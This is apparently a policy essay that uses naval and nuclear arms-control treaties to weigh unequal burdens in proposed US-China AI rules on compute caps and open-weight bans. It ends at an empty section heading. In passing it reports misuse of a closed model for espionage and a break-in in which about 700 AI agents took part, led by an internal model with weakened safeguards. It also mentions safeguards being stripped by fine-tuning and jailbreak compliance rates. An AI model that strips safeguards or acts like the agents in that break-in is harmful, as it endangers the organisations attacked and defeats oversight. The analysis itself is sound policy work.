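The Washington treaty limited the size and guns of each cruiser but not how many a country could build, so naval competition moved to cruisers. Britain wanted many smaller ships with 6-inch guns to protect its long trade routes. The United States, which had fewer bases abroad, wanted larger, longer-range ships with 8-inch guns. The 1927 Geneva conference failed largely because of this difference.

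In 1929 President Herbert Hoover proposed to solve the problem with a formula, which became known as the yardstick. The idea was not entirely new. According to the lecture *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, Hughes had asked the navy's senior advisers for a "Yardstick" before the Washington conference. The general form was:

equivalent tons = actual tons × age factor × gun factor

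In an example with invented factors, a new American cruiser of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns counts in full. A British cruiser of 7,500 tons gets a factor of 0.7 because it is ten years old and a factor of 0.8 for its 6-inch guns, so it counts as 7,500 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 4,200 tons. If the British can raise the gun factor to 0.95, it counts as about 5,000 tons. Over a fleet of 50 such ships, that change equals almost four of the American cruisers. An argument about how many ships each side may have then becomes an argument about the factors, and each government can work out in advance which factors suit it.

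TIME reported that the disarmament commission in Geneva adjourned without debating the formula. Hoover's representative had offered to explain the details in confidence, but neither Britain nor Japan had asked to see them. Hoover and the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, then made more progress by accepting the principle that their navies should be equal. Papers Past's *Naval Armaments* records that in July Hoover held back three new American cruisers while the two governments worked out what equality would mean.

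Others used the yardstick to argue for the conclusion they preferred. *The American Fleet*, a January 1930 press comparison in Papers Past, counted guns and ships under the name "yardstick" and found that the United States had "overwhelming superiority" in destroyers, submarines and naval aircraft.

The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 divided cruisers into two classes by gun size and set separate limits for each. It also extended the pause in battleship building to 1936. The treaty contained no formula (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

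| Cruiser limit (tons) | United States | British Commonwealth |
|---|---|---|
| Guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 |
| Guns of 6.1 inches or less | 143,500 | 192,200 |
| Total | 323,500 | 339,000 |

These limits imply an exchange rate. The United States got 33,200 more tons of heavy cruisers than Britain, and Britain got 48,700 more tons of light ones. If the two fleets were equal overall, a ton of light cruiser was worth 33,200 ÷ 48,700, or about 0.68 tons of heavy cruiser. The treaty also let the United States build 15,166 tons of light cruisers for each of its last three 10,000-ton heavy cruisers that it gave up. At that rate, a light ton was worth about 0.66 heavy tons, almost the same as before. If the United States had made all three exchanges, its cruiser total would have risen to 338,998 tons, two tons less than Britain's.

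The two governments only had to agree on a deal that implied a light cruiser was worth two thirds as much, not on why it was. It also helped a great deal that neither seriously expected to fight the other, so a mistake in the rate would have been embarrassing but not dangerous. Washington and Beijing can't assume that a mistake would be as harmless for them.

AI analysts already have a yardstick of this kind, the H100-equivalent, but its only factor is peak speed. Negotiators could add factors for memory and software, though they should expect arguments like those over gun calibres. An option to exchange one kind of chip for another at a fixed rate might also work, because both kinds do similar jobs.

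An exchange rate between compute and open weights would be much harder to defend than one between heavy and light cruisers. Negotiators could compare cruisers by how they would fare against each other in battle, but no experiment would show how many FLOP a published model is worth. An exchange would also be hard to undo. If China received a higher compute limit for withholding ten models and then published them, nobody could recall the weights, even if Washington lowered the limit again.

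### Unequal missile totals

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, produced an agreement in May 1972 that openly set higher limits for the Soviet Union than for the United States. It limited each side to the long-range ballistic missile launchers it already had or was building. The table uses figures from Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), which reproduces the agreement with a commentary.

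| Missile launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| On land, 1972 | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| On submarines, base level | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Highest number allowed on submarines | 710 | 950 |

Either country could increase its submarine launchers to the higher figure, but only by dismantling an equal number of older launchers. The totals therefore did not change, and the Soviet Union remained 38 percent ahead.

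President Gerald Ford later explained why Washington had accepted this, in a memoir passage reproduced in the Ford Presidential Library's *The Vladivostok Summit Meeting on Arms Control*. The agreement did not limit bombers, of which the United States had far more. It also did not limit how many missiles could carry several warheads, each aimed at a separate target. The United States had already put such warheads on almost half its missiles, and the Soviet Union had deployed none. Soviet missiles, however, carried bigger warheads.

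The agreement therefore limited a Soviet lead and counted American leads that it left unlimited as the offset. Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator who distrusted the Soviet Union, argued that this was a bad bargain because it locked the United States into a four-to-one disadvantage in payload, the total weight that a country's missiles can carry.

Henry Kissinger, who had led the negotiations for President Nixon, answered Jackson by disputing his baseline in *Backchannel Message From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. He wrote that critics should compare the agreement with having no agreement, not with equal numbers. Without the agreement, the Soviet Union would have kept building. The United States had no programme that would have added to its payload in the next five years, so the agreement "stops nothing on our side that we had planned". Kissinger was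 drafting talking points and had every reason to make the agreement look good, but his logic is sound. Measured against what the United States would otherwise have built, its burden was close to zero.

That argument did not satisfy the Senate. Jackson proposed an amendment asking the president to make sure a later treaty did not limit the United States to "levels of intercontinental strategic forces" below the Soviet Union's. The Senate passed it by 56 votes to 35 on 14 September 1972, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*.

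The amendment did not define "levels", and Jackson used several definitions. Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, collected them in Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009). On 3 August Jackson wanted the same number of land-based and submarine-based missiles. On 11 August he wanted equal launchers after taking payload into account, and by 7 September he was including bombers. According to an article in the Congressional Record (1972), he said that "technology cannot substitute for numbers", which ruled out counting the American lead in warheads as compensation. Krepon thinks the vagueness was useful to Jackson because it let him judge whether any later treaty met his standard.

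Congress endorsed another undefined promise when it approved the agreement. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 92-448* (1972) quotes a declaration in which both governments recognised each other's security interests "based on the principle of equality". Washington and Beijing have made similar promises about fairness and reciprocity, which would be no more help in settling a dispute over numbers.

### Equal totals and what to count

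Ford met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, near Vladivostok in November 1974. One option was to let the Soviet Union have more launchers and the United States more missiles with multiple warheads. The Defense Secretary and the military chiefs urged Ford to hold out for equal numbers, although they doubted that Moscow would agree. Moscow did agree, and each country could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers in total, of which up to 1,320 could be launchers for missiles with multiple warheads.

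An equal ceiling could require unequal cuts. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which grew out of the Vladivostok agreement, would have lowered the limit to 2,250 launchers and bombers for each country. By the figures the two governments exchanged that year, the Soviet Union had 2,504 and would have had to remove 254, while the United States had 2,283 and would have had to remove only 33. The American side could call the limit equal, but a Soviet critic could say that his country was making nearly all the reductions.

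Negotiators made the totals equal partly by agreeing not to count what they found hardest to compare. Firmage and Henry point out that the Vladivostok ceiling left out British and French nuclear forces, as well as American aircraft based in Europe, even though those aircraft could reach the Soviet Union. In effect, the Soviet Union kept its larger missiles in exchange. The Daedalus article *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I* describes settling these old disputes as an achievement, but adds that the agreement brought no substantial controls on existing or planned weapons.

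One dispute of this kind lasted almost five years. The United States thought a new Soviet bomber, the Backfire, might be able to reach American territory and should count towards the 2,400. The Soviet Union called it a medium-range aircraft. Croker (2012) traces the argument from Vladivostok to the summit that concluded SALT II in 1979, and notes that American officials disagreed among themselves. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the negotiators also could not agree on how to treat cruise missiles. They eventually put some of the limits on these in a separate protocol that would expire at the end of 1981.

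The Senate never voted on SALT II, because President Carter asked it to delay after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both countries said they would observe the limits anyway. In 1986 President Reagan, who accused Moscow of violations, announced that the United States would no longer base its decisions on the limits. The treaty's fate is therefore weak evidence about whether equal totals were a good idea.

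Chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia could easily cause the kind of counting dispute that the Backfire bomber did, because equal totals would mean little until the parties had decided which country's total included those chips. An AI agreement could also face domestic opposition like that behind the Jackson amendment. Even if a cap on American compute were worth accepting for something less visible in return, American opponents could easily attack the cap because it would be a simple number.

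A bargain like that of 1972, which relied on advantages its text did not protect, would be especially fragile in AI. The Soviet Union began testing missiles with several separately aimed warheads in 1973 and deployed them within about two years, so the American lead in warheads lost much of its value as compensation. In AI, an advantage could disappear in months, since China's lead in open models is only about three months. If Beijing accepted a ban on publishing because Washington had accepted a compute cap, one strong American open model could change who was giving up more. Even the 1972 agreement's five-year term, which was meant to be short, would be far too long.

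### START II: equal wording, different missiles

The second Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START II, is the closest precedent for a rule that is equal in wording but unequal in effect. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed it in January 1993. It limited each country to 3,500 long-range nuclear warheads and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. Submarines could still carry missiles with multiple warheads, up to a total of 1,750 warheads for each country.

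Russia kept most of its warheads on land, while the United States kept most of its missile warheads at sea. The ban had a safety rationale. A land-based missile with ten warheads is a tempting target because an attacker can destroy all ten with one or two warheads, so the missile's owner may feel pressed to fire first in a crisis. A submarine is much harder to find. Even so, some members of the defence committee of the Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, considered the provisions discriminatory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma*.

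Critics in the Duma argued that once Russia had scrapped its large missiles and retired other old ones, its force could fall to about 1,500 warheads. Lev Rokhlin, who chaired the defence committee, estimated that Russia would need another 500 to 700 single-warhead missiles to get back to the treaty's limit, at a cost of $40 billion to $50 billion, which it could not afford.

They also objected to a rule on "downloading", which let a country comply by removing warheads from a missile instead of destroying the missile. The treaty generally allowed a country to remove up to four warheads per missile. Most American land-based missiles with multiple warheads carried three, so removing two left a legal single-warhead missile, while most of the Russian ones carried ten and would still have had an illegal six after removing four. NTI describes an exception that let each country remove five warheads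 from each of 105 missiles, which helped Russia keep some of its six-warhead SS-19s. Russia still had to destroy many more missiles than the United States.

The United States could also return warheads to missiles that had spare room. By one Russian estimate, it could store 2,000 removed warheads and reinstall them if the treaty ended. The critics called this its "reconstitution potential" and thought it as unfair as the cuts themselves.

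Many supporters in Moscow agreed that the treaty favoured the United States, but they compared it with what would happen without a treaty. They argued that Russia's missiles were ageing and its forces would shrink either way. Vladimir Lukin, who chaired the Duma's international affairs committee, warned that the United States would keep more than 8,000 warheads if Russia rejected START II. On these figures, Russia would have about 1,500 warheads with or without the treaty, and the treaty would reduce the American lead from more than five to one to a little over two to one. Opponents replied that Russia could extend the life of its old missiles, or put three warheads on a new one, if the treaty did not forbid it. The two sides therefore disagreed about what Russia could afford without the treaty.

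### Why START II failed

Yeltsin sent the treaty to the Duma in 1995, but the Duma did not vote on it for five years. The Arms Control Association attributes the lack of support partly to a perception that Russia had conceded too much. Other causes were unrelated to the treaty's terms. In 1998 the Duma was feuding with Yeltsin over his choice of prime minister. It postponed its debate on the treaty after American and British air strikes on Iraq that December, and again when NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999. Many members also objected to NATO's expansion towards Russia.

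The two governments tried to repair the unequal effect in 1997. They moved the deadline for destroying weapons from the start of 2003 to the end of 2007, by which time many of the Russian missiles would have reached the end of their service lives. They also agreed to aim for 2,000 to 2,500 warheads in a third treaty, so that Russia would not have to build hundreds of missiles to keep up. They kept the ban on multiple warheads. The new president, Vladimir Putin, pressed for approval, and the Duma voted in favour in April 2000.

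Missile defence was a separate dispute. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles, and the United States wanted to build more than it allowed. The Carnegie Endowment (2000) explains that Russia relied on this restriction to be sure its missiles could get through. Under the Duma's law, START II therefore could not take effect until Washington had approved several 1997 agreements related to the ABM Treaty, and an American withdrawal from that treaty could be grounds for Russia to leave START II. American officials insisted the two treaties were independent.

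The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and Russia abandoned START II the next day. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes START II's demise to the American withdrawal. The withdrawal was the immediate cause, since the Duma had accepted START II's unequal terms two years earlier.

But the two causes were partly linked. Several Duma members argued that multiple warheads were a cheap way to overwhelm missile defences, so the ban would hurt Russia more if the United States built such defences. Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, reported that leaving START II also freed Russia from limits on land-based missiles that military experts in Moscow considered onerous. Missile defence gave Russia the reason to leave, and because the treaty's terms were unequal, Russia gave up little by leaving.

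A ban on open weights would resemble START II. It would forbid the open models in which China is strong while permitting the closed models in which the United States is strong, possibly for a good safety reason. American laboratories could comply easily by keeping their models on their own services, just as the United States could comply with START II by removing a few warheads. American chip controls would be the counterpart of missile defence, because tightening them after signature would increase the ban's burden on China. Beijing might well ask for a right to withdraw if Washington tightened them.

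The complaint about stored warheads is even more relevant. Under a per-run cap, American laboratories would keep their chips and could start a much larger run as soon as the agreement ended, while Chinese laboratories, with fewer chips, could not. Chinese developers would have a similar advantage under a ban on publishing model weights, since a company that had kept its weights private could put them online within hours. Each country would therefore have reason to fear the other's sudden withdrawal, and the weights would reach users much sooner than anyone could put a stored warhead back on its missile.

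### Freezing a head start

A test ban stops future nuclear tests but leaves each country with what it learned from past ones. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. China, which had not yet tested a weapon, called the treaty a fraud meant to preserve the nuclear monopoly of countries that had. It tested its first bomb the following year.

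The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 banned all nuclear explosions. By then the United States had carried out 1,030 tests and China 45. Chinese officials often pointed out how few tests their country had carried out, and some Chinese experts worried that the Americans could use computer simulations based on much more test data to maintain and even improve their weapons. China also asked to exempt peaceful nuclear explosions, but dropped the demand late in the negotiations. It held its last announced test in July 1996 and signed the treaty in September.

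In *Social States* (2008), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argues that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty put real limits on China's military power and that nobody paid or forced Beijing to accept them. He thinks China signed largely to avoid being seen as the country that had blocked the treaty. If he is right, a country may accept an unequal burden for the sake of its reputation. Its commitment may still be cautious. China has not ratified the treaty, but the US Senate gave it an easy reason to wait by rejecting ratification in 1999.

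A cap on training runs would have a similar effect if it exempted finished models. American laboratories would keep what they had learned from larger runs, such as which methods still work at that scale. But this head start would probably be shorter than the one from nuclear tests, because governments kept their test data secret, while AI methods spread through published papers, staff who change employers, open weights and distillation. Chinese models lag American ones by only about seven months, despite much smaller training runs.

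Pakistan has made the same objection about the materials for nuclear weapons. A proposed treaty would ban further production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium for weapons. In 2009 the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-country negotiating body in Geneva, agreed on a plan to start talks. Because the body works by consensus, Pakistan was then able to block the plan, and the negotiations have still not begun. Pakistan argued that a ban on production alone would lock in India's larger stocks, and it wanted the treaty to cover existing stocks too. It also complained that a 2008 decision by nuclear exporters let India import uranium for its power stations and save its own for weapons.

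A production ban would require almost no change from the United States, which stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964 and weapons plutonium in 1988. China has a far smaller stock and is the only one of the five officially recognised nuclear powers that has not publicly declared an end to production.

A freeze worsens the relative position of the country that is behind only if its stock would otherwise have grown by a larger percentage than its rival's. China's stock of AI chips has recently grown more slowly than the American stock, so Beijing would now have only a weak version of Pakistan's complaint against a freeze on chip stocks.

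Chips also wear out much sooner than plutonium does. If a freeze allowed countries to replace broken chips, the American lead could last as long as the agreement. If it banned replacements, both stocks would shrink, and the country with newer chips would lose them more slowly. Negotiators would therefore have to agree on replacements before either side could say how much of a head start it was accepting.

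## Deciding whether an unequal effect is justified

If two countries ban a pesticide because it causes cancer, the one that manufactures it loses more, but few people would call the ban unfair for that reason alone. An AI rule can also burden mainly one country because the dangerous activity happens mainly there. Once negotiators have measured an unequal effect, they have to decide whether the location of the dangerous activity explains it.

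Negotiators can ask four questions in order. Does the restricted activity cause the risk? Would the rule reduce that risk? Could a less uneven rule reduce it just as well? Does the rule treat equal risks alike, whichever country they come from? The order saves work because negotiators don't need to look for alternatives to a rule that wouldn't reduce the risk. The government that wants the rule should supply evidence that the rule would reduce a real danger. The country with the heavier burden is better placed to propose alternatives, because its developers know which ones they could accept.

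### What publishing weights adds to the risk

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can't withdraw them, monitor how people use them or keep its safeguards in place. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that users can remove safeguards cheaply by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new data. Users sometimes weaken the safeguards this way by accident. Licence terms are a poor substitute for these controls. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes.

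Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is particularly worried about biology. In a July 2026 company statement, he wrote that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while building a defence would take years even in the best case.

The July industry letter that Microsoft published argues that defenders need models as capable as those the attackers use, and that closed models can also be breached or misused. The break-in at Hugging Face supports the point about defenders. Closed models couldn't tell the defenders from the attackers, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open model instead. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the open model analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacking agents in hours, a task that would usually take days.

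A different incident supports both sides. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a suspected Chinese state-linked group had used its Claude model to automate an espionage campaign against roughly 30 organisations. Imran Khalid points out in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026) that the operation ran on an American model through a commercial interface, and that Anthropic caught it. Keeping the weights private did not stop the attackers from using the model, but it let Anthropic detect the misuse, whereas no developer would have been monitoring them if they had downloaded an open model.

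The relevant risk is what publishing a model adds to what attackers could already do. In July the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so publishing a model rarely creates a new hacking ability. It does give abilities that are several months old to people whom a closed developer might have refused or caught. That danger is real, but smaller than a list of everything the model can do would suggest.

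### Whom does withholding delay?

Withholding weights helps only if it delays people who would misuse the model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models two groups that cannot download a powerful AI system. Capable adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal the weights, distil a hosted model or wait for another laboratory to publish something similar. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software, often have fewer ways to get a substitute.

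Each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, λ, so its expected wait is 1 ÷ λ. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. To compare the groups, Commey adds up the time each spends with a substitute, counting later years for less at a discount rate, ρ, of 0.35 a year:

access = λ ÷ (ρ × (λ + ρ))

This gives adversaries about 2.1 discounted years of access and defenders about 1.9. Discounted access always rises with λ, so withholding favors capable adversaries over defenders if and only if the adversaries find substitutes faster.

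At these rates, a defender would also gain more from publication than an adversary would. After one year of withholding, an adversary has a 61 percent chance of having found a substitute and a defender has a 50 percent chance. Publishing the weights raises both to 100 percent, adding 39 percentage points for the adversary and 50 for the defender.

This calculation is not enough to justify publication, because it leaves out casual attackers, who have little money or skill and would probably never have found a substitute. Publication raises their chance of access from about zero to 100 percent, a larger gain than either of the other groups gets. The calculation also leaves out the harm from being unable to recall the model, and how useful the model is to each group. In one of Commey's counterexamples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but still gain more from publication,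 because the model is five times as useful to them.

When Commey includes these factors, the best policy at the same two rates is to give selected defenders the model first and publish it with safeguards 1.72 years later. Publishing at once with safeguards is a close second, permanent withholding is third, and publishing with minimal restrictions is last. The safeguards help even though experts can remove them, because Commey assumes they deter 62 percent of casual misuse.

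Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Permanent withholding was best in 2.5 percent of the cases with the least casual misuse and 38 percent of those with the most. The adversaries' speed mattered less, since withholding was best in 25 percent of cases when they were slowest and 13 percent when they were fastest. These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, and nobody has measured the underlying rates. But they suggest that negotiators should spend more time finding out how many low-skilled attackers an open model would help, and less time arguing about how fast spies can steal a withheld one.

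A shared ban would also lower the rates at which both groups find substitutes, because other laboratories' open releases are one source of them. In Commey's model the rates for separate routes add up. Suppose such releases contribute 0.5 per year to each group's rate and a treaty ends them all. The adversaries' rate falls to 0.45 and the defenders' to 0.20, so their expected waits rise to 2.2 and 5 years. The ban delays adversaries by more than a year, as intended, but also delays defenders by three and a half years. Such a treaty would need to give defenders some other access to strong models.

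A ban on publishing models would not protect either government from the adversary it fears most, the other government, because each can use its own laboratories' unpublished models. Amodei notes that the most dangerous Chinese model may be one that a laboratory trains in secret and gives only to the army. Fear of the other country's military is therefore a bad reason to ban publishing. A treaty between the two countries would also leave developers elsewhere, such as France's Mistral, free to publish, and it could not remove copies already in circulation.

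### Would a less uneven rule do as well?

An alternative to a ban is to test each model for specific dangers and stop only those that fail. The two approaches could treat Kimi K3 differently. Uren reports that it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of ability. Yet Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that a joint British and American evaluation found it significantly below other frontier models in cyber capability. A ban based on general ability could have stopped K3 for skills that had little to do with hacking. K3 might have passed a cyber test, although it would also have needed to pass a biological one.

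Testing has to be realistic to be an equal alternative to a ban. Examiners would need to fine-tune the model for harmful purposes themselves, as OpenAI did before it published its gpt-oss models in 2025. If a test can't detect a serious biological danger in time, it doesn't work as well as a ban, and its less uneven effect on developers is no longer a sufficient reason to choose it.

Another option is to delay a model's public release while giving chosen defenders early access. Commey calculates the chance that these defenders put protection in place before the model becomes public and before adversaries find a substitute. If defenders take about five months on average and adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year, a 90-day delay succeeds 42 percent of the time and a 180-day delay succeeds 59 percent of the time. A full year raises this to 70 percent, and a longer delay can't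 raise it above 72 percent, so most of the benefit comes in the first six months. With slow defenders and fast adversaries, even a year's delay succeeds only 11 percent of the time.

Treating equal risks equally requires applying the same tests and delays to American open models as to Chinese ones, and requiring closed developers to protect their weights. A thief can run a stolen closed model without the developer's monitoring, so a treaty that banned publishing weights but ignored theft would treat similar dangers differently, mostly to the benefit of American companies.

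On present evidence, negotiators can much more easily justify blocking the release of models that fail a good test of biological or cyber risk than banning every open model above a general capability score. If all the models that fail are Chinese, Beijing would have a reason to ask for something in return, but it could not fairly call the rule discriminatory.

### Do the largest training runs carry the most risk?

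The case for a compute cap is that dangerous abilities are likely to appear first in the largest training runs. More compute generally makes a model more capable, and a developer cannot be sure before training a model what it will be able to do. Nobody has had time to prepare defences against an ability that no earlier model had. By the time a smaller laboratory reaches the same level, others have usually studied the danger for months.

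The Hugging Face break-in adds a reason to act before release. According to Commey, OpenAI's investigation identified an internal research model, running with reduced safeguards, as the main cause. The public never had access to the model, so a ban on publishing weights would have made no difference. A test before release would have come too late, because the harm happened during testing.

A cap might not have prevented the break-in either. Nearly 700 agents took part, and a per-run cap does not limit how many copies of a model a laboratory runs at once. Better containment during tests would have addressed the cause more directly. A treaty could also allow runs above the threshold if inspectors first approved the containment and the developer's plans for using the model internally. This rule would still burden American laboratories more, because they do more of the large runs, but they could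 keep the models. The case for a firm cap is stronger if negotiators fear that a model could become uncontrollable during training, because supervision may not be enough to prevent that.

These arguments only partly answer an American complaint of unfairness. They justify focusing a rule on the largest runs, even if those are all American, but not setting the limit at any particular level. Özcan and colleagues call a model's size an imperfect proxy for its capabilities and risks, and compute has the same weakness. Suppose an American laboratory plans a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a Chinese one plans 6 × 10²⁵, but the Chinese laboratory gets three times as much out of each FLOP. Its model would be as capable as an American one trained with 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore block the American run but allow the Chinese one, even though the Chinese model would be more capable.

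A capability threshold would catch both, but only after training. Negotiators could use the amount of compute to decide which training runs need advance approval, and capability tests to decide how the finished models may be used. Washington would then have less reason to complain, because a Chinese model that proved as dangerous as an American one would face the same restrictions on its use.

### Safety or containment?

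Chinese officials often describe American restrictions as attempts to hold China back. On 27 July, China's commerce ministry objected to Washington "stigmatizing Chinese companies on all manner of groundless pretexts", in a translation by Sinocism (2026). It also accused Washington of "AI hegemonism", according to Reuters' *China says US threatens AI firms over alleged model copying* (2026). In September, Xinhua reported the ministry as saying that the distillation accusations showed the United States was pursuing a "computing power monopoly" and suppressing competition. These statements were about sanctions and alleged copying, but a Chinese delegation would probably bring the same suspicion to a shared safety rule.

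Some Chinese experts made a similar charge about the proposed American ban on Chinese models, saying that Washington fears losing its technological hegemony (Zhang, 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*). The article appeared in Global Times, a state-run newspaper, so it is better evidence of the official mood than of independent opinion. Moonshot, a Chinese company, denied distilling other models to make K3. It also expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

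Some Western critics share the suspicion. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that controls on compute began as a way to prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI but became a way to slow China, and that this made cooperation on safety harder. Amodei wants global safety tests that would include China, and in the same statement he supports keeping powerful chips out of China so that it cannot build better models than the United States. The two positions are consistent, but a Chinese reader could easily suspect that the tests serve the same purpose as the chip controls.

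American critics fear the opposite, that China would support limits to catch up. Dodge and Hochberg make a strong version of this case, arguing that a treaty would restrain only the United States. China's behaviour in September gives this fear little support. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had just called on AI companies to slow down, which gave Beijing a convenient opportunity to agree. Instead, Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reported that a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, responded with a warning about "fear-mongering". Guo may have been reacting mainly to Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security.

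The next day Guo said that China took the risks seriously and wanted safeguards to stop AI "from getting out of control". Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) also quotes him supporting the United Nations as the main place to make rules. These statements make it harder to dismiss China's objections as indifference to safety. Beijing could still decide later that a cap would help it catch up, particularly if American runs moved further ahead.

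### The July debate over Chinese models

The American debate in July 2026 shows how a rule based on a model's origin differs from one based on its capabilities. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that a ban on advanced Chinese models was regaining momentum. Officials had considered several partial bans the year before, including rules to protect American supply chains, but colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation had blocked them all. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, said the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

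Within days the administration shifted its case to intellectual property. Officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model and threatened sanctions, while praising open-weight models in general. On 27 July Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open models, and that banning American businesses from using them would do little for safety because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. No blanket ban had followed by 28 July, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026).

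One way to classify these proposals is to imagine that an American company had published exactly the same weights.

| Proposal | What triggers it | Would it cover the same model from an American company? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese models | The developer's country | No |
| Liability for companies that host Chinese models | The developer's country | No |
| Sanctions on Chinese firms for covert distillation | The developer's conduct and country | No |
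| Safety tests for all sufficiently capable models | The model's capability | Yes |

A developer's country of origin can matter for some risks, because its government may be able to force it to hand over customers' data or hide a flaw in its software. In 2024 the United States banned products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, largely because Russian law could compel it to help the intelligence services. But a model's origin doesn't affect whether it can help a terrorist make a pathogen. A shared rule based on origin would also make little sense, since each country would be banning the other's models.

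Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes the same cyber, biological and loss-of-control tests for every model on the American market. The article calls it a "smokescreen for protectionism" to claim that Chinese open models are too risky but American ones are not. Its preferred tester is a neutral international agency, which would also suit a treaty better than a single government would.

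A test that applies to everyone can still be a disguised ban. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes a standard for both American and foreign models, and predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing. Parts of the standard address real security problems. NIST found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for American models. But the standard would also measure ideological alignment with a foreign adversary, which has little to do with mass harm, and the article openly aims to "degrade" China's AI developers. An identical model from an American company would fail too, so the comparison in the table does not detect this kind of bias. China similarly requires developers of public AI services, Chinese or foreign, to satisfy political content controls that American models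 would struggle to meet. A shared safety rule should include neither the ideological test nor the political content controls.

### Signs of pretext

Negotiators can't observe motives, but they can look for signs in a draft and in how each government defends it:

- The threshold is just below a rival's best model, nobody proposed that level until the model appeared, and no test results show that the danger begins there.
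- The draft exempts the proposer's own industry from restrictions on equally risky activity. An exemption for finished models would protect American laboratories under a compute cap, and one for models already published would protect Chinese developers under a weights ban.
- The reason changes while the target stays the same. In July the American case against Chinese models moved from security towards copying within days, although officials may well have believed both.
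- The proposer refuses an alternative that would reduce the risk as much at a lower cost to the other side.

None of these proves bad faith. A government may want to protect people from dangerous models and also welcome the damage to a competitor. If the rule passes all four questions, negotiators can accept it despite the competitive motive, but they have reason to insist on independent tests and precise wording, which leave the government less room to misuse the rule later.

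Refusing an alternative is the most useful sign because either side can test for it by offering one. Beijing could offer to let outside examiners test its most capable models before publication, with a ban only on those that fail. Washington could offer to let inspectors supervise its largest training runs instead of a low cap. A government that rejects such an offer should be able to name the danger the alternative would leave.

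## Repairing an uneven rule and keeping it under review

A rule that fails any of the four questions about risk needs a new design. Even a rule that passes all four may burden one country so heavily that its government won't sign unless the other country offers something in return.

### One threshold for open and closed models

Negotiators could drop the word "open-weight" from a restriction and apply it to every model that fails the same test for dangerous capabilities. American policy has tended to treat open and closed models separately. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls for frontier AI, Washington's January 2025 rules created an export category for closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The White House framework of August 2026 also leaves out open models.

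A shared threshold may still stop mainly open models. Suppose developers may not offer the public any model that gives useful help with more than 5 of 100 dangerous biology tasks. An American closed model and a Chinese open model each help with 40 before their developers add safeguards. Filters and account checks bring the closed model down to 3, so it passes. Users can strip the filters from the open model, so the examiner tests it without them and it fails.

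But unlike a ban based on a general capability score, the test gives the Chinese developer a way to pass, such as leaving dangerous biology out of the training data. The developer could then publish a model that is excellent at writing code but poor at helping to make pathogens.

Capability thresholds work less well for training runs, because a model's capabilities can be tested only after training. Even Scher and colleagues, who would prefer to limit training by capability, use FLOP for this reason. A partial solution is to set two compute thresholds, one for supervision and a higher one for prohibition. Two of the proposals compared by Koopmanschap and Barten, Miotti's and Aguirre's, require licensing or monitoring above 10²⁵ FLOP and prohibit runs above 10²⁷. In the earlier worked example, the American laboratory planned a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the Chinese one a run of 5 × 10²⁵. Under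 these thresholds, both runs could go ahead with supervision.

The drawback is that supervisors gain a great deal of power. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, American and Chinese inspectors must both give written consent before any training run in the supervised range can start, so either country's inspectors could block a run by a laboratory in the other.

### Different thresholds and dates

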